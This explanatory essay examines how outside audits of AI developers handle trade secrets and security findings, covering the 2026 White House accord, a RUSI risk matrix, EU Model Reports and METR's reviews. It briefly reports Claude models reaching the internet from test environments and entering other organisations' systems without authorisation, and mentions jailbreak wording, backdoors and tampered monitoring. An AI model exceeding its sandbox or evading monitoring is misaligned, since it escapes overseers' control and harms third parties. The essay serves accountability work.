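# How outside audits of AI developers protect trade secrets and security findings

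## What an outside audit of an AI developer involves

In an outside audit of an AI developer, an independent organisation examines a company that trains AI models, with access to material the public cannot see. The auditor checks the company's claims and practices against stated criteria and records each weakness, breach or unsupported claim as a finding. Outside scrutiny is ordinary for company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains, but it is new in AI. Most outside assessments of AI systems still rely on public information and on products that anyone can use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest proposal so far for improving them.

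To check anything important, an auditor has to see the developer's trade secrets, meaning information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Some of what the auditor sees would also help a thief or an attacker. A good audit adds to this risk because it produces a single written record of the company's weaknesses.

### Verification, evaluation and auditing

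Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against a standard, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The standard might be the company's stated policies, the regulations that apply to it or best practice in the industry. They count systems as "frontier" if they are no more than a year behind the best, while most laws set the threshold by the amount of computing power used in training.

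Suppose a developer states that no single employee can copy the weights of its best model out of the company. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. An auditor verifies the claim by checking whether any single employee could copy them out. Evaluating the arrangement means judging whether it is good enough. Two employees working together might still steal the weights easily, and a security standard might require protection against that. So a developer can pass verification and fail evaluation. A developer that makes few claims gives the auditor little to verify.

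AI researchers often use "evaluation" to mean something narrower, a test of one model, such as giving it a few hundred hacking problems and counting how many it solves. An auditor may well run such tests, but they show much less than an audit of the company does. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. They say that risk comes from digital systems, computing hardware and governance acting together, and that a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

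Events in 2026 support them. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from the company's test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A score for the models' hacking skill would not have shown that they could reach the internet from those environments. Model tests are even less able to detect some other failures. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) relays a New York Times report that, according to company email, staff at OpenAI had raised concerns about model cybersecurity, without result, months before a breach at Hugging Face that has since led to a class action against the company.

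An audit of the whole company therefore has a wider scope. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover deliberate misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour by the systems themselves, information security (theft of a model or of user data) and social effects such as addiction to AI. Such an audit also exposes more confidential information. An outsider can run many model tests through the same interface that customers use, without learning any secrets. For a company audit, the paper's list of things to examine includes model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. How much of this an auditor sees depends on which of four assurance levels the audit aims for.

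Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that test or insure AI systems and would presumably gain from more auditing, so their claim that the need is urgent deserves some caution. Their definition is still useful.

### The steps, and where secrets change hands

The auditor and the developer first agree which claims, systems and risks the audit covers, and what criteria the auditor will measure them against. The developer shares little secret material at this stage, though even a scoping call can reveal that an unreleased model exists. The bigger danger is a scope that is too narrow. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a firm that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. (Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance.) Brundage and colleagues would let auditors adjust the scope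 as problems emerge and define their own measures rather than merely confirm the ones the company picked.

Next the auditor requests evidence, and the developer responds with documents. For the claim about the weights, these might be the company's access policy, a list of every account that can read the files, and several months of logs. This is the first large transfer of secrets, from developer to auditor. The wording of the request matters because the policy will probably look fine on its own if nobody asks for the list of accounts.

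Auditors can't learn everything they need from documents, so they also need access to the developer's systems and people. This access exposes secrets too, often the most valuable ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Under the on-site arrangement, auditors take away only what they remember. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly.

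The auditor then begins testing. Suppose it tries a sample of the accounts on the list and finds that one, which the company set up for a contractor two years ago, still works and can copy the weights in full. Until the auditor reports this, nobody at the company knows it. This is a security-sensitive finding, one whose details would help someone steal, attack or misuse a model, and a thief would want it more than almost anything in the documents.

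The auditor writes up the draft findings and sends them to the developer. Everyone who gets a copy of the draft learns how to steal the model's weights.

Next comes draft review, in which the developer has the right to read the draft and object to errors or to the disclosure of secrets. Some objections are fair. The auditor may have misread a log and missed that an account had lost its permissions a week earlier, or the draft may include a server name that no reader needs. To prove that the log was misread, the developer has to send the auditor more confidential evidence. Other objections are attempts to pressure the auditor. Desai describes a hypothetical case in which an evaluator finds a serious cybersecurity vulnerability in a model, and the developer disputes the finding or pushes to narrow its scope. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct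 factual errors, without undue influence on the conclusions. This is hard to enforce because a single email can both correct an error and press the auditor to change a conclusion.

The auditor then finalizes the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The reasoning is the difficult part, because readers need to know roughly what the auditor examined to judge a conclusion about the weights, but a more exact account reveals more confidential information.

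Distributing the report is the last step and the last transfer of information. Under the same proposal, the company's board and executives get the full text, as do regulators in some cases. Outsiders get a summary or a redacted report, which is published with protected passages removed. Each additional reader of the full text increases the risk of a leak.

Auditing is ongoing because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold, with automated monitoring between periodic deep reviews. For example, if the developer moves its weights to a new data centre, last month's finding about who can copy them is of little use. The proposal is sensible, but it means sharing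 sensitive information with auditors continuously instead of a handful of times.

### Three devices for limiting the exposure

An audit can request evidence as a document package, a set of documents fixed in advance that every audited developer submits for review. Each company therefore knows beforehand what it will have to share. Reviewers can find a contractor's forgotten account this way only if the package includes the list of accounts.

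A remediation window is a set period between the draft findings and the final report in which the developer can repair a finding. The auditor closes the finding only after retesting and accepting the repair. For example, a contractor's account might have left the model's weights exposed for two years. Once the developer removes the account, a description of it is of no use to a thief. But depending on how the auditor writes up the closed finding, readers may never learn about the two years of exposure.

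A government body receives the full text of a confidential report, under rules that restrict further disclosure. Officials can then act on details that would be reckless to publish, but everyone else has to trust them to do so.

### The White House accord

The choice among these arrangements is urgent because six companies have promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026, and the promise includes almost no instructions.

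On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. The news agency ANI summarized it in *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), published by webindia123.

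Each company commits itself to four "layers":

- Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems. (Alignment is the match between what a model does and what its developers intend.)
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company remedies any issues.
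- An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees and receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and which also has to see that the company remedies what they identify.

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the auditor's task as assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which presumably means as the company intended. In the terms that Brundage and colleagues use, this is verification, with evaluation missing or at least optional, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed. The signatories did agree to meet regularly and draw up safety standards, which might eventually provide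 a stricter measure, but the companies under audit would have written those standards.

The accord carries no penalties. Duball notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, and Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues report that he also suggested a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort, and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. The text leaves room for Congress or regulators to turn the commitments into law later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters the accord was a start.

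The commitments had no dates for the first two months. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the White House then published a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing any work.

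Oddly, the companies are to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would most naturally apply. This order could still work, since companies also appoint financial auditors before the accounts are ready, but the parties may sign contracts before the criteria are set. The description of the auditor's job has also changed. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model is different work from assessing whether a company's controls function. The wording may just be imprecise, but a company can now cite official language for whichever job is lighter.

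The accord contains almost nothing about what determines how well an audit protects secrets and how much it can hide. In the four layers, as ANI reported them, the board committee is the only named recipient of the auditor's report. The layers don't require anyone to send the report to a government body or publish any version of it. The signatories declared that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but customers are not promised even a summary of the report.

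The audit covers "controls, monitoring, and detection", but the commitments don't list the records the company must produce or give the auditor any right to inspect systems or interview staff.

The accord mentions repairs several times, but only in general terms. Companies are to have robust processes for resolving issues promptly, and both the internal team and the board committee must ensure that issues "are remediated". The accord sets no deadline for repairs, and it does not require a retest by the auditor or a record of what the fault was and when the company fixed it. A company could repair the contractor's account overnight, tell the board that all issues were resolved, and fully comply with the accord. Desai also notes that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires.

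Private contracts govern all of this. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers have let outsiders see non-public material, they have mostly done so under bespoke agreements whose terms the public rarely sees. They also found that developers have had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. Legislators have taken up the subject in Illinois's audit law and the FRONTIER Act, but the accord's deadline for hiring is the end of December, and the accord does not oblige the six companies to disclose their hiring terms.

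## What needs protecting, and from whom

A developer's contract with its auditor will almost certainly restrict what the auditor may do with "confidential information", and the easiest clause to write covers everything the auditor sees. Under such a clause, the training method behind the developer's best model is confidential, and so is an email in which a manager tells staff to skip a safety test.

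It helps to sort the material into four kinds, because different people want them and they would leak from an audit in different ways.

| Kind | Example | Likely adversary | How an audit could leak it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade secret | Training methods, training data, model weights | A competitor or a foreign state | Someone copies files from the auditor's computers, or a member of the audit team later works for a rival |
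| Security-sensitive finding | A contractor's old account can still copy the weights | A criminal group or a foreign state | Someone steals or forwards the draft report before the company repairs the weakness |
| Hazardous knowledge | Test logs in which a model gives usable help with a pathogen | A terrorist group or a state weapons programme | An appendix quotes the model's answers |
| Embarrassing or legally awkward fact | Staff released a model before finishing a required test | A litigant | A court orders the auditor to hand over its papers, or the auditor publishes the fact |

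The kinds of information overlap, since the weights of a model that is very good at hacking are both a trade secret and hazardous. The adversaries also overlap, since a foreign government may back a competitor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the three companies sharing information to detect Chinese competitors who extract outputs from their models to catch up. Rivals can do this through an ordinary customer account, so a stricter audit contract would do little to stop it.

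### The legal test for a trade secret

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, splits this definition into three elements: actual secrecy, reasonable protection, and value that comes from the secrecy.

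The test in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) has the same three elements, but its preamble defines commercial value broadly. Information can qualify if its disclosure would probably harm the holder's "business or financial interests", among other things. Read literally, that covers most bad news about a company, because such news costs it money. But the preamble also requires a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and Article 5 protects people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest.

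Weights and training data pass both tests easily, as long as the developer has kept them to itself. A training method can pass even if every step has appeared in a published paper, because the Ninth Circuit accepts novel combinations of public information as trade secrets. Insisting on a confidentiality agreement before an audit isn't a sign of bad faith, because a developer that handed over its training code without one would weaken its trade secret claim, which depends on reasonable measures to keep the code secret.

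Security-sensitive findings fit the definition of a trade secret poorly, and the good reason to protect them is that they are dangerous. A rival could in theory profit from knowing about the contractor's account, so a court might accept that the information has economic value. But most of that value disappears when the company closes the account, whereas the company could keep a training method secret for decades.

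Hazardous knowledge needs protection no matter who owns it. A trade secret's owner may consent to its disclosure, but instructions for growing a pathogen are just as dangerous when the developer agrees to release them. Trade-secret law also does not stop a second laboratory from running the same tests and publishing its findings, because the U.S. Code expressly leaves "independent derivation" lawful. Any protection has to come from other laws or from contract terms written for the purpose.

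Embarrassing facts usually don't qualify as trade secrets under US law. Knowing that a rival skipped a safety test, for example, doesn't help anyone build a better model. A developer has a stronger argument under the EU definition, but would still have to show a legitimate interest in hiding the fact and overcome the exception for misconduct.

An auditor who publishes information that falls outside the statutory definition of a trade secret can still face a claim for breach of contract, because a non-disclosure agreement can cover far more than trade secrets. For audits under the White House accord, the contract's definition of "confidential information" may well matter more than the statute's definition.

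### The RUSI taxonomy and matrix

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to map the security risks. It was produced by a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and draws on three workshops and on consultations with individual experts. These involved 39 people in all, some of them from frontier developers. Google supported the project. The paper covers outside evaluation of closed models, which is narrower than an audit of a whole company.

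It lists seven risks:

- **Model theft:** an adversary gets a working copy of the model, by stealing the weights or by training a replica on its outputs.
- **Capability reconstruction:** an adversary learns enough about the training process to build something similar.
- **Model manipulation:** an adversary alters the model itself, for example by inserting a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** an adversary gets past the safety controls of an unaltered model.
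- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an adversary gets hold of an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access outlives the evaluation, and someone exploits it.

The other categories can lead to an eighth, weaponisation. Hurel and colleagues name state-sponsored groups or competitors as the main suspects for model theft, and state-sponsored groups or criminals for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.

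The Access–Risk Matrix has a row for each of eight types of access and a column for each risk, including weaponisation. Each cell holds a rating and a short reason, unless the risk does not apply. A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means the access meaningfully helps, and a low rating means its contribution is indirect or limited.

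Suppose an auditor asks for the results of a developer's own safety tests. The developer would check the row for evaluation data and results. Model theft does not apply, since nobody can rebuild the weights from a list of scores. Jailbreaking is rated medium because the results reveal known vulnerabilities and defences. Capability reconstruction is also medium, because they reveal what the model can do and where development is heading. Weaponisation is low. Accidental exposure is high, and the stated reason is "sensitive findings and methodologies exposed". The developer should therefore plan more for an auditor emailing the wrong file than for a spy on the audit team. For accidental exposure, the paper recommends secure handling environments, staff training and an agreement on reporting incidents.

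Hurel and colleagues rank the row for evaluation results among the two least risky in their matrix. That is a bit misleading for an audit, because an auditor's draft report is itself a set of evaluation results, and a finding about the contractor's account could lead directly to model theft. They do warn that seemingly low-risk access can enable more serious attacks, and they call their ratings indicative. The matrix also has no row for board minutes, internal emails or staff interviews, and it does not list litigants as threat actors. It applies only to the first three kinds of information, so a developer that cites it to justify withholding an embarrassing email is misusing it.

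### Does confidentiality buy better audits?

The case for confidentiality runs roughly as follows:

1. A serious audit needs deep access to the developer.
2. Deep access creates a risk of leaks.
3. If nobody controls that risk, developers will refuse access or quietly hold material back.
4. So confidentiality buys better audits.

An audit of a whole company needs deep access, since customers can't read its records or interview its staff. Some tests of a model alone need deep access too. Hurel and colleagues cite research by Stephen Casper and others, who argue that testers without crucial context about a model's design may misidentify what causes its behaviour.

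There is less evidence on leaks. The closest case in the RUSI paper is from February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. In another case, a contractor working for Anthropic left open a folder listing websites to use in fine-tuning its models. The press found no sign that anyone had misused it. Neither case was an audit, and the RUSI paper says that its examples don't necessarily come from third-party evaluations and that some of the threats are hypothetical. The lack of an audit leak among these examples doesn't show that auditors can't leak, since few have had deep access for long. But nobody has measured the risk, and an audit can also reduce risk, for example by finding an account that had been exposing the weights for two years.

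Hurel and colleagues cite research showing that access policies vary widely between major AI companies, with some allowing almost no outside access to non-public models. More recently, the chief executives of two of the largest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The article also describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that responded with a list of conditions. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that the same two companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, citing a concern that findings could reveal trade secrets.

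The premise therefore needs amending, because these developers are willing, at least in principle, to let evaluators in, but want a say in what is disclosed. It also applies fully only while audits are voluntary. A law can require companies to accept audits, although a company that resents an audit can still answer every request as narrowly as possible.

Companies may be sincerely concerned about protecting trade secrets. But a developer that wins control over publication to protect its training methods can also use that control to suppress an embarrassing finding by labeling it a trade secret. Outsiders can't tell which it has done because they can't read what it removed.

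I think the argument survives for the evidence that an auditor examines and is much weaker for the auditor's conclusions.

Developers hand over weights and training data more readily if they trust that the material will not leak, and an auditor can keep it confidential while still publishing a verdict. Developers probably also fear a bad verdict and will be less candid if the public is going to read it. But a candid report that only a few people see is useful only if those people act on it, and the only recipient the accord names is a committee of the company's own board.

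### Hard cases

**A published safeguard does not work.** Suppose a developer states publicly that its model refuses to help with chemical weapons, and an auditor finds wording that gets past the refusal most of the time. The model's answers are hazardous knowledge, so the auditor should keep them out of any widely circulated report. The wording is security-sensitive until the developer repairs the safeguard. The fact that the safeguard fails is hard to call a trade secret, because anyone could discover it by testing the public product. Both legal systems generally treat such testing as lawful, although the European Union lets contracts restrict reverse engineering.

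Publishing only the fact that a developer's security claim is false carries some risk, because attackers learn that it is worth searching for the flaw. But customers are relying on that claim. It seems reasonable to delay publication briefly for repairs, but not to withhold the finding permanently.

Suppose that the company's published safety framework requires a biosecurity test before each release, and the auditor learns that managers released a model without waiting for the results. Litigants, regulators and customers would use this finding, but an attacker would gain almost nothing from it. The surrounding details may include real secrets, such as the name of an unreleased model or the schedule for a training run, but the auditor can leave those out without changing the finding.

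The developer has one respectable argument for confidentiality. Employees will say less to auditors if their words may turn up in a lawsuit, and the class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach shows that this worry is realistic. It is a good reason to protect interview notes and the names of junior staff, but not to hide that the company broke its own rule.

Secrecy had a much better justification in the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued on 5 December 2026, but it still had drawbacks. The companies announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the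 public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

No auditor took part, but an auditor could easily come across a similar finding in a developer's test results. The finding is security-sensitive on an unusual scale because the developer can't fix the problem, and everyone who uses the affected cryptography has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will presumably take longer.

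Anthropic had made the opposite choice four months earlier, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in some detail attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in production. Whether an attack affects production systems is a sensible dividing line, and it depends on what an attacker could do with the details, not on their commercial value.

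Withholding the methods makes the claims harder to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because the researchers can share the code and anyone can confirm that it recovers keys. Subtler attacks may need a machine-checked proof, and human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. For the December findings, the public has to rely on the companies and on officials with access.

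The silence also allowed rumours to spread. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes an "information vacuum" that filled with speculation that attackers could soon break into banks and much of the internet. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. The withholding was not the only cause. On 30 November Anthropic had announced a separate, theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which many people confused with the secret findings. On 2 December the National Security Agency called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, while the government said in a separate statement that day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". A clear joint statement at the start of the week might have prevented much of the alarm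 without revealing any algorithms.

The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are also withholding the exact timelines of discovery, which is harder to justify on security grounds. A foreign intelligence service might learn something from those dates about how fast the models are improving, but outsiders could also use them to check whether "promptly" meant days or months. An auditor bound to secrecy about the mathematics could still have confirmed the dates.

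## Fixed document packages for review

An auditor could have used a handful of records, such as the test logs and the first messages to the government, to confirm when the two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses, without browsing either company's files. In a larger audit, a document package that is fixed in advance and the same for every developer similarly limits what the auditor needs to see.

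The main benefit to the developer is advance notice. Its lawyers and security staff can read each document once, decide what to mask and clear it for release, instead of judging a new request every few days. The auditor has no open-ended right to search, so a team member who hopes to work for a rival can't go looking for the training code. A break-in at the auditor also does less damage, because the thief finds only the package. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

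Fixed packages also help outsiders compare developers. If six developers answer the same list, readers can see which one left an item blank. Such comparisons are hard to make now. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators get inconsistent access to models and limited information that they often can't verify, and that the field has no common framework for describing what they get.

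The drawback is that a reviewer can't follow a lead outside the package. If the package leaves out the list of accounts, for example, the reviewer won't find a contractor's old account.

### What belongs in the package

Brundage and colleagues list the documents an auditor should see at each level of depth, though they reject a single format for all audits. In the shallowest audit, the auditor should see formal written statements by company staff, an organisation chart, a list of key people, attestations about how the company trained the model, and a small amount of non-public material on the system. A deeper audit adds the safety case, records of governance decisions and earlier incidents, samples of logs, and an account of how the company allocated its computing power.

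Charnock and colleagues wrote their list for a narrower job, testing a model for dangerous capabilities. It covers four subjects (training data, the set-up in which the model runs, the developer's own test results, and safety measures), each at three levels of detail. For test results, the minimal version is a set of assertions, which may be just yes-or-no answers. The substantial version describes the test methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and the comprehensive version contains the full internal reports and the transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave. The list does not include board minutes or records of release decisions. On employees' access, even the comprehensive version includes only the rules, which would not reveal the contractor's account.

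Most of this material fits into five documents. Many developers already write the first three.

| Document | Contents | What a reviewer can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model card (long versions are often called system cards) | A model's uses, tests, limits and risks | Which results the developer reports, and whether its other documents match them | Whether the tests ran as described |
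| Safety framework | The developer's rules on which risks call for which safeguards | Whether the rules are specific enough for anyone to break them | Whether staff follow them |
| Risk report | The developer's argument that the risk from a model is acceptable | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Whether the evidence is accurate and complete |
| Safety case | A structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe | Which assumptions the conclusion depends on | Whether those assumptions hold in practice |
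| Incident log | A dated record of failures and the company's responses | Whether the company records problems and resolves them | Incidents that nobody noticed or wrote down |

A risk report may contain a safety case, and the two names often describe much the same thing. An incident log is harder to write well afterwards, because by the time a developer learns of a serious incident, the relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or lost. An empty log is also ambiguous, since the company may be safe or may not be looking for incidents. METR made roughly this complaint to Anthropic in 2025, when it recommended that the company put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents so that claims to have found nothing concerning would be more convincing.

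### The Model Report in the EU Code of Practice

The most developed package of this kind comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. The chairs who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

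Signatories produce two main documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's text, sets out the contents of the first, a company-wide safety framework:

- the points during development at which the company will run extra tests, and the reasons for choosing them
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, divided into tiers, with the safeguards each tier requires
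- estimates of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far
- whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to go ahead with a model
- who in the company is responsible for which risks
- how the company will update the framework

A competitor would pay well for the third item, which amounts to a forecast of the company's own progress.

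The Model Report covers one model. Before putting the model on the market, a signatory has to identify its systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory has to add safeguards and assess the model again. It then describes this work in the report. The law firm BCLP summarises the required contents as details of risk identification, analysis and mitigation. After the launch, the Code requires a new assessment whenever certain conditions for updating the report arise.

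The Code also requires a signatory to confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Before the launch, the signatory must send its Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also record a version number, a date and an explanation for every change to the framework, so officials can see what changed and when.

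The Code mostly refers to existing law on confidentiality. The AI Office must follow Article 78 of the AI Act when handling the information it receives, and commercial information stays confidential to the extent that EU law requires. Signatories can therefore send officials more than they would publish.

The package is not completely fixed, because the Code allows the level of detail to vary with the risk and lets small companies comply in a simplified way. Model Reports may therefore be hard to compare. Two efforts could make them more consistent. METR (2025) has released a free template for the framework, with sections on what the Model Report contains and when to update it. The European Commission also describes a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to keep the application of the Code coherent.

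The AI Office also needs enough staff to read the reports. When the Code's chairs finished it, they urged the Commission to expand the Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They worried that the unit's existing staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to monitor the frontier of AI development.

The AI Office has a great advantage over a private auditor because it can look beyond the documents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code also provides for outside evaluators who test the model itself. Charnock and colleagues read its appendices as entitling these evaluators, where appropriate, to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), the training data and past test results, with at least 20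 business days for most evaluations.

### Where a documents-only review stands

Two scales from January 2026, with confusingly similar names, help show how much a reader should conclude from a document review. One, Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

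| Level | Length | Typical company records | What the auditor still can't detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Written statements, organisation chart, attestations about training | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, samples of logs | Problems in areas it did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
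| AAL-3, high | Years | Any record it asks for, including internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception, for example through tampered monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, training data, weights | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible.

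A review of documents alone does not meet even AAL-1, because an AAL-1 auditor also runs its own tests on the model and interviews key staff. A document review can still catch what Brundage and colleagues call glaring gaps between a company's stated policies and its documentation. If a company's framework requires a biosecurity test before every release, for example, a reviewer with the package can report that the test is ticked on the release checklist. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that managers had waited for the results.

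A reviewer who receives more documents must still rely on the developer's word for what they contain, even if the developer hands over its complete safety case, which belongs to AAL-2.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, by what an evaluator receives. AL1 lets the evaluator question the model and provides minimal information about it. AL2 adds some access to the model's internal workings, the ability to retrain it on chosen data, and more information. AL3 gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information. The information labels are loose, since AL1 already includes details of safety filters that the same paper elsewhere classes as "substantial". A contract that promises "AL1" should therefore list the items the evaluator will receive.

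A documents-only review has no place on this scale either, because every level assumes access to the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access can't replace another. Some hidden flaws, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, are very hard to find by questioning the model, even with the entire training dataset, and harder still for someone who can't question the model at all.

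The main objection to document packages is that the developer writes them, so a reviewer can check whether the documents agree with each other and the argument makes sense, but not whether the documents are true. METR's reviews show how much this matters in practice.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, its researchers tried to retrain the model into something dangerous to find out whether a malicious user could. OpenAI says it asked outsiders to review its methods and results, rather than repeat the experiments, because repeating them would have taken a lot of resources.

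METR (2025) and the other reviewers received a small package: an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the retraining data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The preliminary results and the transcripts came from a different model, o4-mini. The reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask for clarifications. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

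METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Three of the six concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test that measures how well a model spots errors in laboratory protocols. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result was especially important. OpenAI fixed problems that had made an earlier version of the test overstate performance, and reran all the models. It also added retraining data that resembled the test more closely. METR brought about these improvements without running the model.

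OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for what would count as too dangerous in biological and chemical risk, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore judge how well OpenAI had measured the danger, but not whether the thresholds were sensible. OpenAI lists the recommendations it adopted in an appendix to the model card. METR puts the total at nine, but METR's own table adds up to eight, probably because METR regards the recommendation on thresholds as only partly addressed.

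The review took place under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post about it. The post originally compared the published paper with the draft to show how OpenAI responded on thresholds. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers pre-release drafts confidential. METR says the removal didn't change its conclusions, but readers can't see what OpenAI changed after the reviewers read the draft.

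### The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly, most recently in October and November 2026. The earliest of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe.

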